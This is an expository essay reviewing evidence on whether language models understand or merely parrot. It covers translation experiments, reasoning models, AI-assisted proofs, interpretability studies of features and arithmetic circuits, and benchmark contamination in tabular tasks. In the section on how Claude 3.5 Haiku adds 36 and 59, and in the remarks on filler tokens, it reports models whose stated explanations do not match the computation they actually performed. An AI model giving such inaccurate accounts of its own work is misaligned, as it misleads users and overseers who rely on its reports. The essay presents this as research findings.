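Qwen with thinking occasionally matched the answer keys exactly, and many of its other translations of the sentences about Mary lacked only one letter of a verb. These results are the hardest to explain under the strong hypothesis. The researchers also tested something very close to a parrot in the strong sense, an n-gram program, which predicts the next token from counts of word sequences. They used it with eight large text collections, none of which contained the answers, and gave it 12 combinations of prompts and partial answers from the two translation tasks. Its most likely next token was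 any part of the right continuation in only one case, and it never matched the first three characters. An n-gram program is crude, so this does not exclude every theory based on surface statistics, but a better one would have to explain how such statistics lead from "mother's" to `756`.

Other results are less impressive than they look. Zimmerman and colleagues report that every model did better than random strings on the translation with letters. But a model could have done that by copying the source sentences, which share "Mary" and parts of the verbs with the answer, and Llama did copy them in several runs. Llama also wrote very few double verbs, with only 68 pairs that counted in its 50 stories under the first prompt, compared with more than 1,000 for each of the other models. The OpenAI model often marked the wrong verb, as in "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly".

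Some of the mistakes are ones a parrot would make. More than half of the OpenAI model's translations of the sentences about Mary contained `vfmqimqiMary`, which means Mary's grandfather. The only relative in the instructions was John's grandfather, so the model seems to have copied the phrase and changed the name. Qwen repeatedly reused the same heroine in its stories, a historical linguist called Dr. Elara Voss, whose name appears dozens of times.

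All the models also did worse as the symbols became less familiar. In an exploratory analysis of seven rules, the best single predictor of performance was whether the rule allowed ordinary English. Most models did worse at writing in rare letter pairs, which involves one main rule, than at using double verbs, which involves two or three. Similarly, a model might be able to work out the shop's debts but do it less well if someone renamed the "paid" column "X7". The strong hypothesis also predicts such a drop, so the experiment counts against it only because the best answers stayed above the level that surface statistics could explain.

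Zimmerman and colleagues call their argument an existence proof. They wanted to show that a model sometimes follows the meaning of an instruction even when it goes against familiar patterns, and a few clear cases are enough for that. They do not claim to have shown human-like understanding, or even reasoning. They looked only at outputs, so they cannot tell whether a model that failed did not grasp the rule or just had trouble producing such odd strings. They also admit that the story prompts differed in more than the role of the list, and that a copying error left two of the three wordings of one prompt identical.

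They conclude that the strong hypothesis fails even for base models, but the evidence for that is thin. Llama was the only base model tested, and its stories in the new language did not reliably contain more rare pairs than the English stories it wrote after seeing the same list. On the digit language, it did no better than random strings of the permitted characters. The evidence against the hypothesis is much stronger for models with later training, which are the ones people use at work.

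### Learning from strings and using language

Llama's results do not settle how much a system can learn from predicting text alone. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) address this question in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of their earlier article defending the study of language models. They argue that many linguists have answered it wrongly because of a bad argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is that language has a rich hidden structure that statistics about strings of words cannot capture, so language models, which train on strings of words, cannot have learned language.

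A system trained on strings need not be limited to representing strings. Futrell and Mahowald compare assuming that it is to inferring that people, who learn language from sounds, can represent only patterns of sound. They do not deny that the older statistical models failed, but they think that judging current models by those failures is like using the Wright brothers' first flights to show that jets cannot cross the Atlantic.

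To turn "The customer who has paid is waiting" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Someone who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would wrongly get "Has the customer who paid is waiting?" In a 2018 experiment by McCoy and colleagues, neural networks learned a rule like this, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. So the training data alone does not determine which kind of rule a model learns.

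Futrell and Mahowald also rely on evidence from inside models. They concede that models sometimes analyze a sentence wrongly or generalize in ways people would not. But they agree with the psychologist Gary Lupyan that these systems "actually work", and they find it hard to maintain that the best models do not understand language at all.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that a general-purpose network can learn language if it has a simple rule for reducing its prediction errors, a way of keeping track of words that are far apart, and a large body of text. Lupyan takes the models' use of language as proof. Critics had faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw the correct tree diagram of a sentence according to one theory of grammar. Lupyan answers that a five-year-old cannot draw one either, and that if a model can pass for a person in conversation without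 conforming to the theory, "so much the worse" for the theory.

Lupyan also calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence, since it implies that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users cannot tell competent language from parroting. This argument is weak because Bender and colleagues explained in 2021 why intelligent people find meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone put it there, and their explanation applies however many users there are. Lupyan could make a stronger case by citing users who can check the output, such as an accountant who can see whether a query returned the right rows.

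Lupyan's remarks about base models fit the results for Llama. In preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but had trouble writing truly meaningless ones. They seemed to gain that ability after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions and responses, even though the set included no examples of judging grammar. In an informal comparison, GPT-5 was about as good as adults at writing grammatical nonsense, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins" or "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle", one of which was written by a person. If a little extra training is enough, the base model had probably learned most of what it needed from text but could not yet use it on request. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest something similar about their own results.

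### What a model gains by writing out its steps

With the same weights, Qwen had a median score on the digit language of 0.05 when it answered directly and 0.65 when it wrote out intermediate steps first. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie say they think that working in steps like this has made the parrot metaphor obsolete. They accept that the metaphor suited earlier language models, but argue that reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own utterances and can use it to test an approach, notice an error and try again.

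Writing out the total of a column gives a language model a result it can use, even though the total already follows from the entries in the shop's table. Suppose that Ana has open orders for 25 and 10, and the model writes that she owes 35. That figure is now part of its input, so the model can compare it with Ben's debt without adding the orders again. If it then finds that one of Ana's orders was cancelled, it can write a correction and continue from there. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can solve a wider class of problems if they produce intermediate steps than if they must answer at once.

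Feeding text back into a system does not by itself refute the strong hypothesis, since an n-gram program also bases each new word on the words it has already produced. But an n-gram program does not get better at sums by writing more. If a model does, the steps must contribute to its answers, though their wording may matter less than it seems. Kempt and Lavie mention experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning on certain tasks. On those tasks the model evidently benefited from the extra computation, and a reader who took the visible steps as a record of its reasoning could be wrong.

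Kempt and Lavie reject the part of the parrot description that treats the models' output as mere recombination, but keep the part that says the models lack understanding. They believe that reasoning can be a behavior that people and machines learn by imitating successful reasoners, and that understanding helps but isn't required. They describe the models' reasoning as brittle, because it lacks common sense and because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They also worry that people who think of the models as parrots will underestimate them and be less prepared for the risks.

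### A proof and an algorithm from November 2026

Results in mathematics and theoretical computer science are even harder for the strong hypothesis to explain. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much quantum computers can save by reading less of their input than ordinary computers. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The result means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had read and understood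 the proof. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has also certified it.

Later that month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that need cable. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they themselves had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

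Nobody had a proof of the conjecture or an algorithm of this kind before, so the models cannot have copied them, although they had no doubt trained on earlier work about both problems. Blind luck cannot explain the results either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a proof checker can only accept or reject what a model proposes. The published papers on the conjecture described it as open, so a model following surface statistics would most likely have produced another partial result.

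Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so the fact that this proof can be described the same way is not enough to support the strong hypothesis. Its defenders have to explain how knowing which words occur near which could lead to a combination of techniques that is valid at every step. Nobody has explained this, and these two results make it much less likely that anyone will.

The results show that a model can do some tasks whose solutions were not in its training data, so someone doing everyday data work, such as an accountant with an unusual table, need not assume that the model will fail just because nobody has published a similar one. But the results are little help in predicting how often it will succeed. A research system needs only one success if a checker can identify and discard its failures. If one attempt in 1,000 works, a system that makes 5,000 independent attempts has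 a better than 99% chance of at least one success, but a bookkeeping program that was right that rarely would be useless.

Office requests are also less precise than mathematical conjectures. The statement of a conjecture determines what would count as a proof of it. But if a model counted Ben's cancelled order as a debt, a formal checker could catch the mistake only if somebody had first specified that cancelled orders don't count.

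## The view that the mechanism behind a success decides

A model that totals 20 new order lists correctly must have some way of adding, but the totals do not show what it is. Keller and Eisenmann borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Correct totals show that a language model solves the problem, and engineers know the chips and the matrix multiplications in detail. But nobody wrote the procedure the model follows, and researchers have traced only small pieces of it.

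Some philosophers and researchers think that usefulness shows only that something inside a model works, and that how it works decides whether the model understands. Beckmann and Queloz defend a detailed version of this view. They distrust behavior as evidence because a language model can store an enormous number of memorised answers and shortcuts, so a performance that would show understanding in a person may not show it in a model.

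### What each tier of understanding requires

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish three tiers of it, each of which requires a different structure inside the model.

Conceptual understanding requires features. A feature must respond to one thing in all the forms in which it can appear. In the shop's list of orders, "Paid: no", "still open", "outstanding" and the German "unbezahlt" would all have to activate the same feature. Beckmann and Queloz take support here from Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who in 2023 called concepts "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition". (Melanie Mitchell is not the Margaret Mitchell who helped to write the parrot paper.)

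State-of-the-world understanding requires a model to link features in ways that match the facts, such as linking Marie Curie to physics. Some of these links stay fixed after training, but others have to change as the model reads. For example, if the owner adds that Ana has just paid, whatever represents Ana's debt must change.

Principled understanding requires a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs, so the model no longer depends on stored cases. A circuit that could add up any set of open orders would qualify.

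The tiers do not replace the cruder mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" in which verbatim memory, shallow rules of thumb and general circuits run at once and jointly produce the output. They therefore think we should ask which mechanisms produced a particular answer, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models understand.

Lin also rejects the choice between a parrot and a mind, but sets a different standard. Lin takes functional understanding to be roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and thinks current models have a good deal of it in bounded domains. Because the models lack a body, learning that continues during use, and a stable internal state, Lin denies that they have the kind of understanding that comes with experience. Lin advises asking which tasks a system can perform reliably, which testers can find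 out without examining its internals. If a model got every order list right by using a hundred unrelated tricks, Lin could credit it with functional understanding of order lists, whereas Beckmann and Queloz would first want to know what the tricks were.

### How researchers find a feature and test it

When a model processes text, each layer produces a vector, which is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. The vector specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a property, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property.

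To look for a feature, a researcher can train a small separate program called a probe. She collects the layer's activity for texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then trains the probe to tell them apart. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activity and w and b are learned numbers. A positive score means the property is present. If a layer had only two neurons, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, activity of (3, 1) would score 4 and activity of (0, 2) would score −3.

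Researchers can use probes to find only the features they think to look for. Models also represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, so a single neuron usually contributes to many features. Sparse autoencoders address both problems. They are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity using a much larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most units near zero. Ideally, each unit then corresponds to one feature.

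Beckmann and Queloz describe how Templeton and colleagues found such a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and nothing else made it respond as strongly. This didn't show that the model used it, since a probe or an autoencoder can pick up information that plays no part in the output. To test that, the researchers held the unit at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

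Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions to test longer chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it could have memorised. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer, though they also found signs of such a link alongside the two steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

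The method has serious limits. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the researchers trace the steps in a "replacement model", in which more interpretable parts stand in for some of the original ones. Lindsey and colleagues then check the result by intervening in the original model. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases existence proofs. Sparse autoencoders are also disputed. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that these tools can seem to interpret even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A feature's label is therefore weak evidence until someone changes the feature and sees the output change as predicted.

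### Grokking, or the late discovery of a rule

The clearest case of principled understanding comes from a tiny model that does only one kind of sum. In 2023, as Beckmann and Queloz describe, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained it on part of the addition table without giving it the rule.

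The model soon got every training example right but still failed on the sums the researchers had held back. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out which rule the model had learned. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, and scores each possible answer c by a quantity like this one:

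```text
cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)
```

For 55 + 71, the answer 13 scores 1, the maximum, because 126 − 13 is exactly one full turn. But with k = 1, the neighboring answer 14 scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. Higher values of k make the peak sharper but create false peaks elsewhere. With k = 2, the wrong answer 69 also scores 0.998, but it scores almost −1 with k = 1. The model adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

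The researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training and found that the jump was less sudden than it looked. The model first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circuit while the memorised answers were still in place, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last stage. The change was driven by weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages keeping a long list of separate answers, and models trained without it did not grok.

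Grokking shows that a network trained only on examples can do more than store them. But a model trained only on one small table is very unlike a commercial language model, and the result does not show that a chat assistant learns the rules it needs for office work in the same way.

### Board positions and planetary orbits

Othello-GPT is the standard example of a model that tracks a changing situation. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or any rules. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still produced legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

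Li and colleagues trained probes to read each of the 64 squares from the model's activity. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. But a complex probe may compute much of the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes for "mine" and "yours" instead, and these read the board almost perfectly. Both groups also altered the internal board, for instance by flipping a disc, and the model responded with moves that were legal only on the altered board. A model that relied only on which moves usually follow which would have had no internal board to alter.

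Later work found that the model has a board but also relies on narrower rules. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it seemed to use its board less near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. Other researchers found that it updates the board using many local rules, such as one that applies only when somebody plays A4 and certain neighboring squares are occupied. It also has neurons that track how far the game has gone and favor moves that are common late in the game.

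In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for a world model in a transformer trained on simulated orbits. The transformer predicted very accurately where planets would go next. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been a small step if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Instead, the forces it predicted implied strange formulas that were not Newton's law and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers concluded that the model had developed heuristics specific to its original task.

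Their method is useful because it doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. It involves asking a different question that the same structure should answer. A system that represents the shop's open orders should be able to calculate what each customer owes, but also how many orders are open, or what Ana would owe if she returned one item. The rule "Take the largest open order" doesn't help with either of these further questions.

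### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" in a single step, without writing anything out. Several features respond to each number, some to its rough size and others to its last digit. From there, the computation runs along two paths at once:

1. On the rough path, features for adding something near 57 feed into one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92.
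2. On the exact path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for a sum that ends in 5.
3. The two results combine. Among numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the model answers 95.

The exact path works like a small lookup table, much as most people know by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But people who add on paper do not usually estimate the total separately and then fit the last digit to it.

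When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the computation, which used the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those that people wrote in its training data, while the adding circuit came from adjustments to its weights that no text describes. An accountant who asks a model how it reached a total may therefore get a correct account of how a person would do it. (Models can also explain a rule correctly and then fail to apply it, which is a separate problem.)

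The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in text that contained no written sums. In a table of monthly business figures, it was active where the cost column went from $26,880 to $35,820, after rising by roughly $9,000 a month. In a list of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

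This is good evidence against the strong parrot hypothesis. The wording around a journal citation has almost nothing in common with a cost column, yet the same part of the process handles both, and it tracks a fact about numbers. But before that part can work, the model has to recognise that the situation calls for addition and pick out what to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work. In the shop, the model decides at this step whether Ben's cancelled order counts.

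### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do sums by a general method or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. They studied four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on sums with two numbers. To find the circuit, the set of components that produces the answer, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different sum and checked whether the answer changed. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums.

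Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, did most of the computation in the later layers. Each responded to a simple pattern. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron was active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell within some range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. No single neuron produces 158, but many small increases in its probability add up to make it the most likely answer.

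To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell more on sums that fit that type's pattern than on other sums, as it should if the neurons do what they are labelled as doing. The average drop was only 29 percentage points, from 95%, because other heuristics still supported the right answer. When the researchers switched off several of the types that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further.

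The bag of heuristics also produces errors that would be hard to foresee from the sum, unlike the errors of a person who forgets to carry, which one can predict from the digits. On the sums that the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer too little support, even though there were slightly more of them than on the sums it got right.

Nikankin and colleagues found no grokking either. They examined Pythia, a model whose developers published its state at many points in training. At the earliest stage they examined, the heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance, and more heuristics accumulated gradually after that. The researchers warn that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and that the result may not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time.

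Other small models show that a transformer can do better. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model only on addition and found that it handled the digits in parallel streams but did badly on a rare kind of sum. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, reported that they had verified the whole algorithm of an addition model, including the edge cases, and knew of no way it could fail. General training on text evidently doesn't push a model that far, perhaps because a method that is nearly always right already gets almost all of the reward.

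Calling something a heuristic can also make it sound worse than it is. If Claude's rough estimate is always within 4 of the true sum and the last digit is always right, the two together determine the answer, which would make this a correct, if unfamiliar, method of addition. Whether it is more than a trick depends on whether each part is reliable over the whole range of inputs, and the traced examples do not establish that.

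### Finding a cell in a table and a value in a program

*NeedleInATable* (2025) treats finding the right cell as the basic ability behind everything else a model does with tables. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined how 16 models do this by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from other tokens to the one it is processing. Attention spreads over the whole table in the early layers and narrows to a few cells in the middle layers. When asked which nation won the most gold medals, Llama 3.1 concentrated on the header "Gold" and the cell "China", the answer. The table's contribution to the output grows in the later layers.

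The researchers then blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. In models based on Llama, blocking it in the last quarter did little harm, which suggests that these models had already extracted the relevant information by then. In models based on Qwen, accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter was blocked, so the sequence of scanning, locating and answering is not universal.

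The researchers also checked, on 200 simple lookup questions, whether the right cell was among the 20 that got the most attention in the middle layers. When it was, Llama answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen 71.2%. When Llama answered wrongly, the right cell was still among those 20 about half the time. These are small models from 2024, and current ones are much more accurate, but the result shows that a model can give the right cell a lot of attention and still answer wrongly.

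This evidence supports the modest conclusion that the models do more than continue a table with likely words, since they use the question to pick out particular cells. But the question about gold medals shares a word with the header "Gold", so matching words could explain part of that success. A better test would be to ask which nation most often finished first.

Programs make such a test easier, because the name of a variable need not reveal its value. Consider this one:

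```python
a = 7
b = 3
c = a
d = c
```

The value of `d` is 7, and the only reliable way to find it is to follow the chain from `d` to `c` to `a` and ignore `b`. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports on a transformer trained on problems like this. In the last of three training phases, its accuracy improved sharply, and it could follow chains of different depths wherever the correct value appeared in the program.

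To find out how, the researchers used interchange interventions. In the example above, they would run the model on a second program in which `a` is 4, copy the activity of one component from that run into the first run, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 4. If it does, that component carries the value along the chain. This is stronger evidence than a high score because it shows where in the model the value travels. But as with modular addition, the model learned only this task.

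Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying "9", but other features respond to the form of the expression and make it use the 9 as an intermediate result. Word counts alone would hardly explain why the same sum leads to "9" in one place and helps produce "27" in another.

### Whether a useful shortcut counts as understanding

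A model can contain a circuit that reasons correctly and still give a wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", because mechanisms that respond to content outweighed the circuit. Similarly, a model might contain everything it needs to read "paid" as "still open" when a note in the file says so, but still follow the word's usual meaning.

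Work by Merullo and colleagues suggests that the crude and general mechanisms are distinct and can be partly separated. When they removed the weights that matter to only a few inputs, the models largely lost the ability to recite training text and to answer factual questions from memory, but mostly kept the ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied document.

Whether a shortcut deserves any credit depends on why it works. "Take each customer's largest open order" happens to fit the shop's five rows, but it captures nothing about debt. Any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, so a feature that encodes this captures something about addition, however narrow. It seems reasonable to call the feature, but not the largest-order rule, a small piece of understanding, even though both take little computation and give right answers.

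Melanie Mitchell and other critics have argued that language models merely combine heuristics, or templates for programs, that they picked up in training. Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this description but reply that a stored procedure can still embody a grasp of structure. They call this crystallised understanding, as opposed to the fluid kind, which involves finding a new principle on the spot. The mathematical results of November 2026 make it hard to maintain that models can only replay procedures. But nobody has published the mechanism behind those proofs, so on this view the results leave open whether the models understand.

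People would fail a strict version of the test. They memorise the one-digit sums, estimate, guess from context and reason less carefully when a conclusion sounds plausible or implausible. Many who carry the 1 correctly could not explain why it works. People are also bad at reporting how they think, and when Anthropic published the work on Claude, it remarked that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. A mismatch between a model's method and its explanation therefore can't show by itself that the model lacks understanding, or most people would lack it too.

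Beckmann and Queloz think that language models still differ from people. People can notice that a shortcut has failed, override it and look for a few principles that cover many cases, while a language model, in their view, resembles a large committee whose members differ wildly in expertise and rarely consult each other. This description fits the circuits they discuss, which produce an answer in one step, but it less clearly fits a model that writes out its work, finds a mistake and starts again. It may also overstate how often people look for principles, since many bookkeepers follow a procedure for years without looking for the one behind it.

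A better reason to apply a stricter test to models is that we lack the background knowledge about them that we have about people. When a person adds ten order lists correctly, we can expect her to manage the eleventh, because we know roughly how people learn to add and how little they can memorise. Ten correct totals from a language model are weaker evidence that it will add the eleventh list correctly. Evidence about mechanisms could fill that gap by showing which cases a method covers. At present it rarely does, because researchers have mostly traced how small or older models handle short prompts. An accountant who gives a model a long spreadsheet also has no way to see which circuits produced the total.

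However, she can ask the model to show its work before it answers. If Claude does a sum in one step and then says it carried the 1, that explanation is false. If it writes out the columns first, the carrying can be part of how it reaches the total, and she can check every line.

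## Whether success comes from data seen in training

Nobody has published the shop's list of orders, so a model that works out what Ana and Ben owe cannot have memorised the answer. Memorisation is harder to rule out in most tests of structured tasks, because they use public tables and code from the same websites where developers collect training data. A model that has already seen a table with its answers, or a bug with its fix, can succeed by repeating what it saw, as people expect a parrot to do.

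Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model may benefit from it even if it can't recite any of that material. Contamination doesn't prove that the model copied, but it means a high score is no longer good evidence of ability. Similarly, a student who saw the exam paper in advance might have passed anyway, but her mark is no longer good evidence that she knows the subject.

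### Tables that models knew by heart

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 part of a well-known table and asked for the next part word for word, which could be the rows after the opening ones, a row from the middle of the file, or a single distinctive value such as a passenger's name. Nobody can work out a passenger's name from an age and a ticket price, so a model that keeps getting such values right must have seen them. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six tables public before 2021. They had essentially memorised four in full, including the Titanic's passenger list and a table of iris flower measurements. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised any of the newer tables.

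They then measured how much this memory improved the models' predictions. They showed the models 20 rows with answers and asked for the answer to another row, such as whether a passenger survived. GPT-4 was correct for 96% of the Titanic passengers. After the researchers changed a few unimportant digits and disguised the names, its accuracy fell to 82%, close to the 79% that a simple statistical method achieved. Alterations like these lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average across the memorised tables, but made no real difference on the newer ones. GPT-4 stayed at about 78% on a newer table that used incomes from a 2022 survey.

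The models relied even more on memory when they predicted share prices. Given the values of the NASDAQ index on the previous 20 days, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which the data did not cover. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022.

GPT-4 evidently used general knowledge about how age, work and income are related to reach 78% accuracy on the income table. Its accuracy fell to 57% when the researchers replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the numbers. Using such knowledge is more than recalling rows, but we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4 understands those connections or has only learned statistics about words.

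Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, looked for signs that models had seen a table in training even when they could not recite it. In some of their five-option questions, the model had to choose the missing values in a row with about a fifth of its columns hidden. In others, it had to pick the only real row. The researchers asked the same questions about altered versions of each table. In one version, they shuffled each column separately, which preserved how often each value appeared but broke up the rows. In another, they replaced names and categories with codes.

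Silvestri and colleagues found signs of contamination in four of eight public tables: the Titanic list, the iris measurements, census incomes and credit card defaults. On the census table, the recitation tests from 2024 had detected nothing in the same models. The multiple-choice test is clearly more sensitive, but it may also flag models that never saw the table. It counts a model as contaminated if the model does significantly better than random guessing on the real table. A model that has learned that first-class tickets cost more could do that on the Titanic list without having seen any of its rows. The models also did fairly well on the shuffled Titanic list, so part of their advantage came from having learned which values are common. Their accuracy fell substantially on the coded version, as it should if they had memorized the table, but codes would also make general knowledge about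 ships and fares useless. The researchers did not measure how many points contamination adds to a score.

### Tabula-8B and the value of always guessing the same answer

Tabula-8B is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that its developers trained further on about four million tables, so that it could predict a missing value in a table it had never seen. They reported that it beat leading statistical methods by 5 to 15 points when each method had only a few examples to learn from. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports a retest on 165 public data sets and concludes that the model's success probably did not reflect any general ability with tables.

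They first compared the model's accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common answer. All five of the recent papers on such models that they surveyed had left out this comparison. Lift is the model's accuracy minus the baseline. In a data set about strokes, Tabula-8B was right about 94.9% of patients, but 94.9% of the patients had not had a stroke. A program that always answered "no stroke" would have been just as accurate while missing all 51 strokes among 1,000 such patients, so Tabula-8B's lift was zero.

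A model with zero lift can still have some skill. Suppose a model flagged 40 of the 1,000 patients and was right about 20 of them. It would also score 94.9%, because the 20 strokes it caught would offset the 20 false alarms, but a doctor might still find it useful. Gorla and Puduppully therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa would be about 0.41 for this imaginary model, but it was 0 for Tabula-8B.

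The average accuracy of Tabula-8B, 63.4%, concealed large differences between kinds of task:

| What the model predicts | Data sets | Median lift, in points | Data sets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quarter of the values a number falls in | 46 | 32.6 | 5 |
| One of two answers | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| One of several categories | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |

On 65 of the 165 data sets, Tabula-8B did no better than a program that ignored the row. Its good average came mainly from the quartile tasks, in which the model predicts which quarter of the values, ranked from lowest to highest, a number falls in. Many of these tasks concern share prices.

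Gorla and Puduppully then searched Tabula-8B's training tables for the data sets on which it had done best, and found leaks in eight of the top ten. The clearest case was a data set about women's employment, on which it scored 99.6%. All 753 rows, including the answers, were in the training tables. Some column names differed slightly, such as "k618" for "kids618", so a simple search for duplicates would miss them.

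In the Bitcoin data set, the model had to predict the quartile of the day's closing price. The training tables contained the same days and prices, in some cases four times. The task also had a flaw unrelated to training. One of the inputs was the adjusted closing price, which is usually almost identical to the closing price.

In another data set, the task was to give the day of the week for workouts on Peloton exercise bikes. None of the workouts was in the training tables, but the date of one, 30 November 2021, appeared with "Tuesday" in 844 records from unrelated tables, including one of transit delays in Toronto. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage. That name is debatable, since a model that has learned which day a date fell on has learned a fact it can use elsewhere. But the model's score of 99.4% doesn't show that it can calculate a weekday, which dates in 2090 would test better.

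A control model shows what the training on tables contributed. It was the same Llama 3, trained on about 50,000 general instructions with no tables among them. On the 119 data sets with two or more categories, the control was right 58.6% of the time and Tabula-8B 63.5%, so the control recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. That percentage makes the control look better than it was, because always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 57% of the time, which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. The control's lift was only 1.6 points, compared with 6.5 for Tabula-8B, so training on tables did add something. Contamination probably explains much of the difference, because eight of the ten data sets that contributed most to it had leaks.

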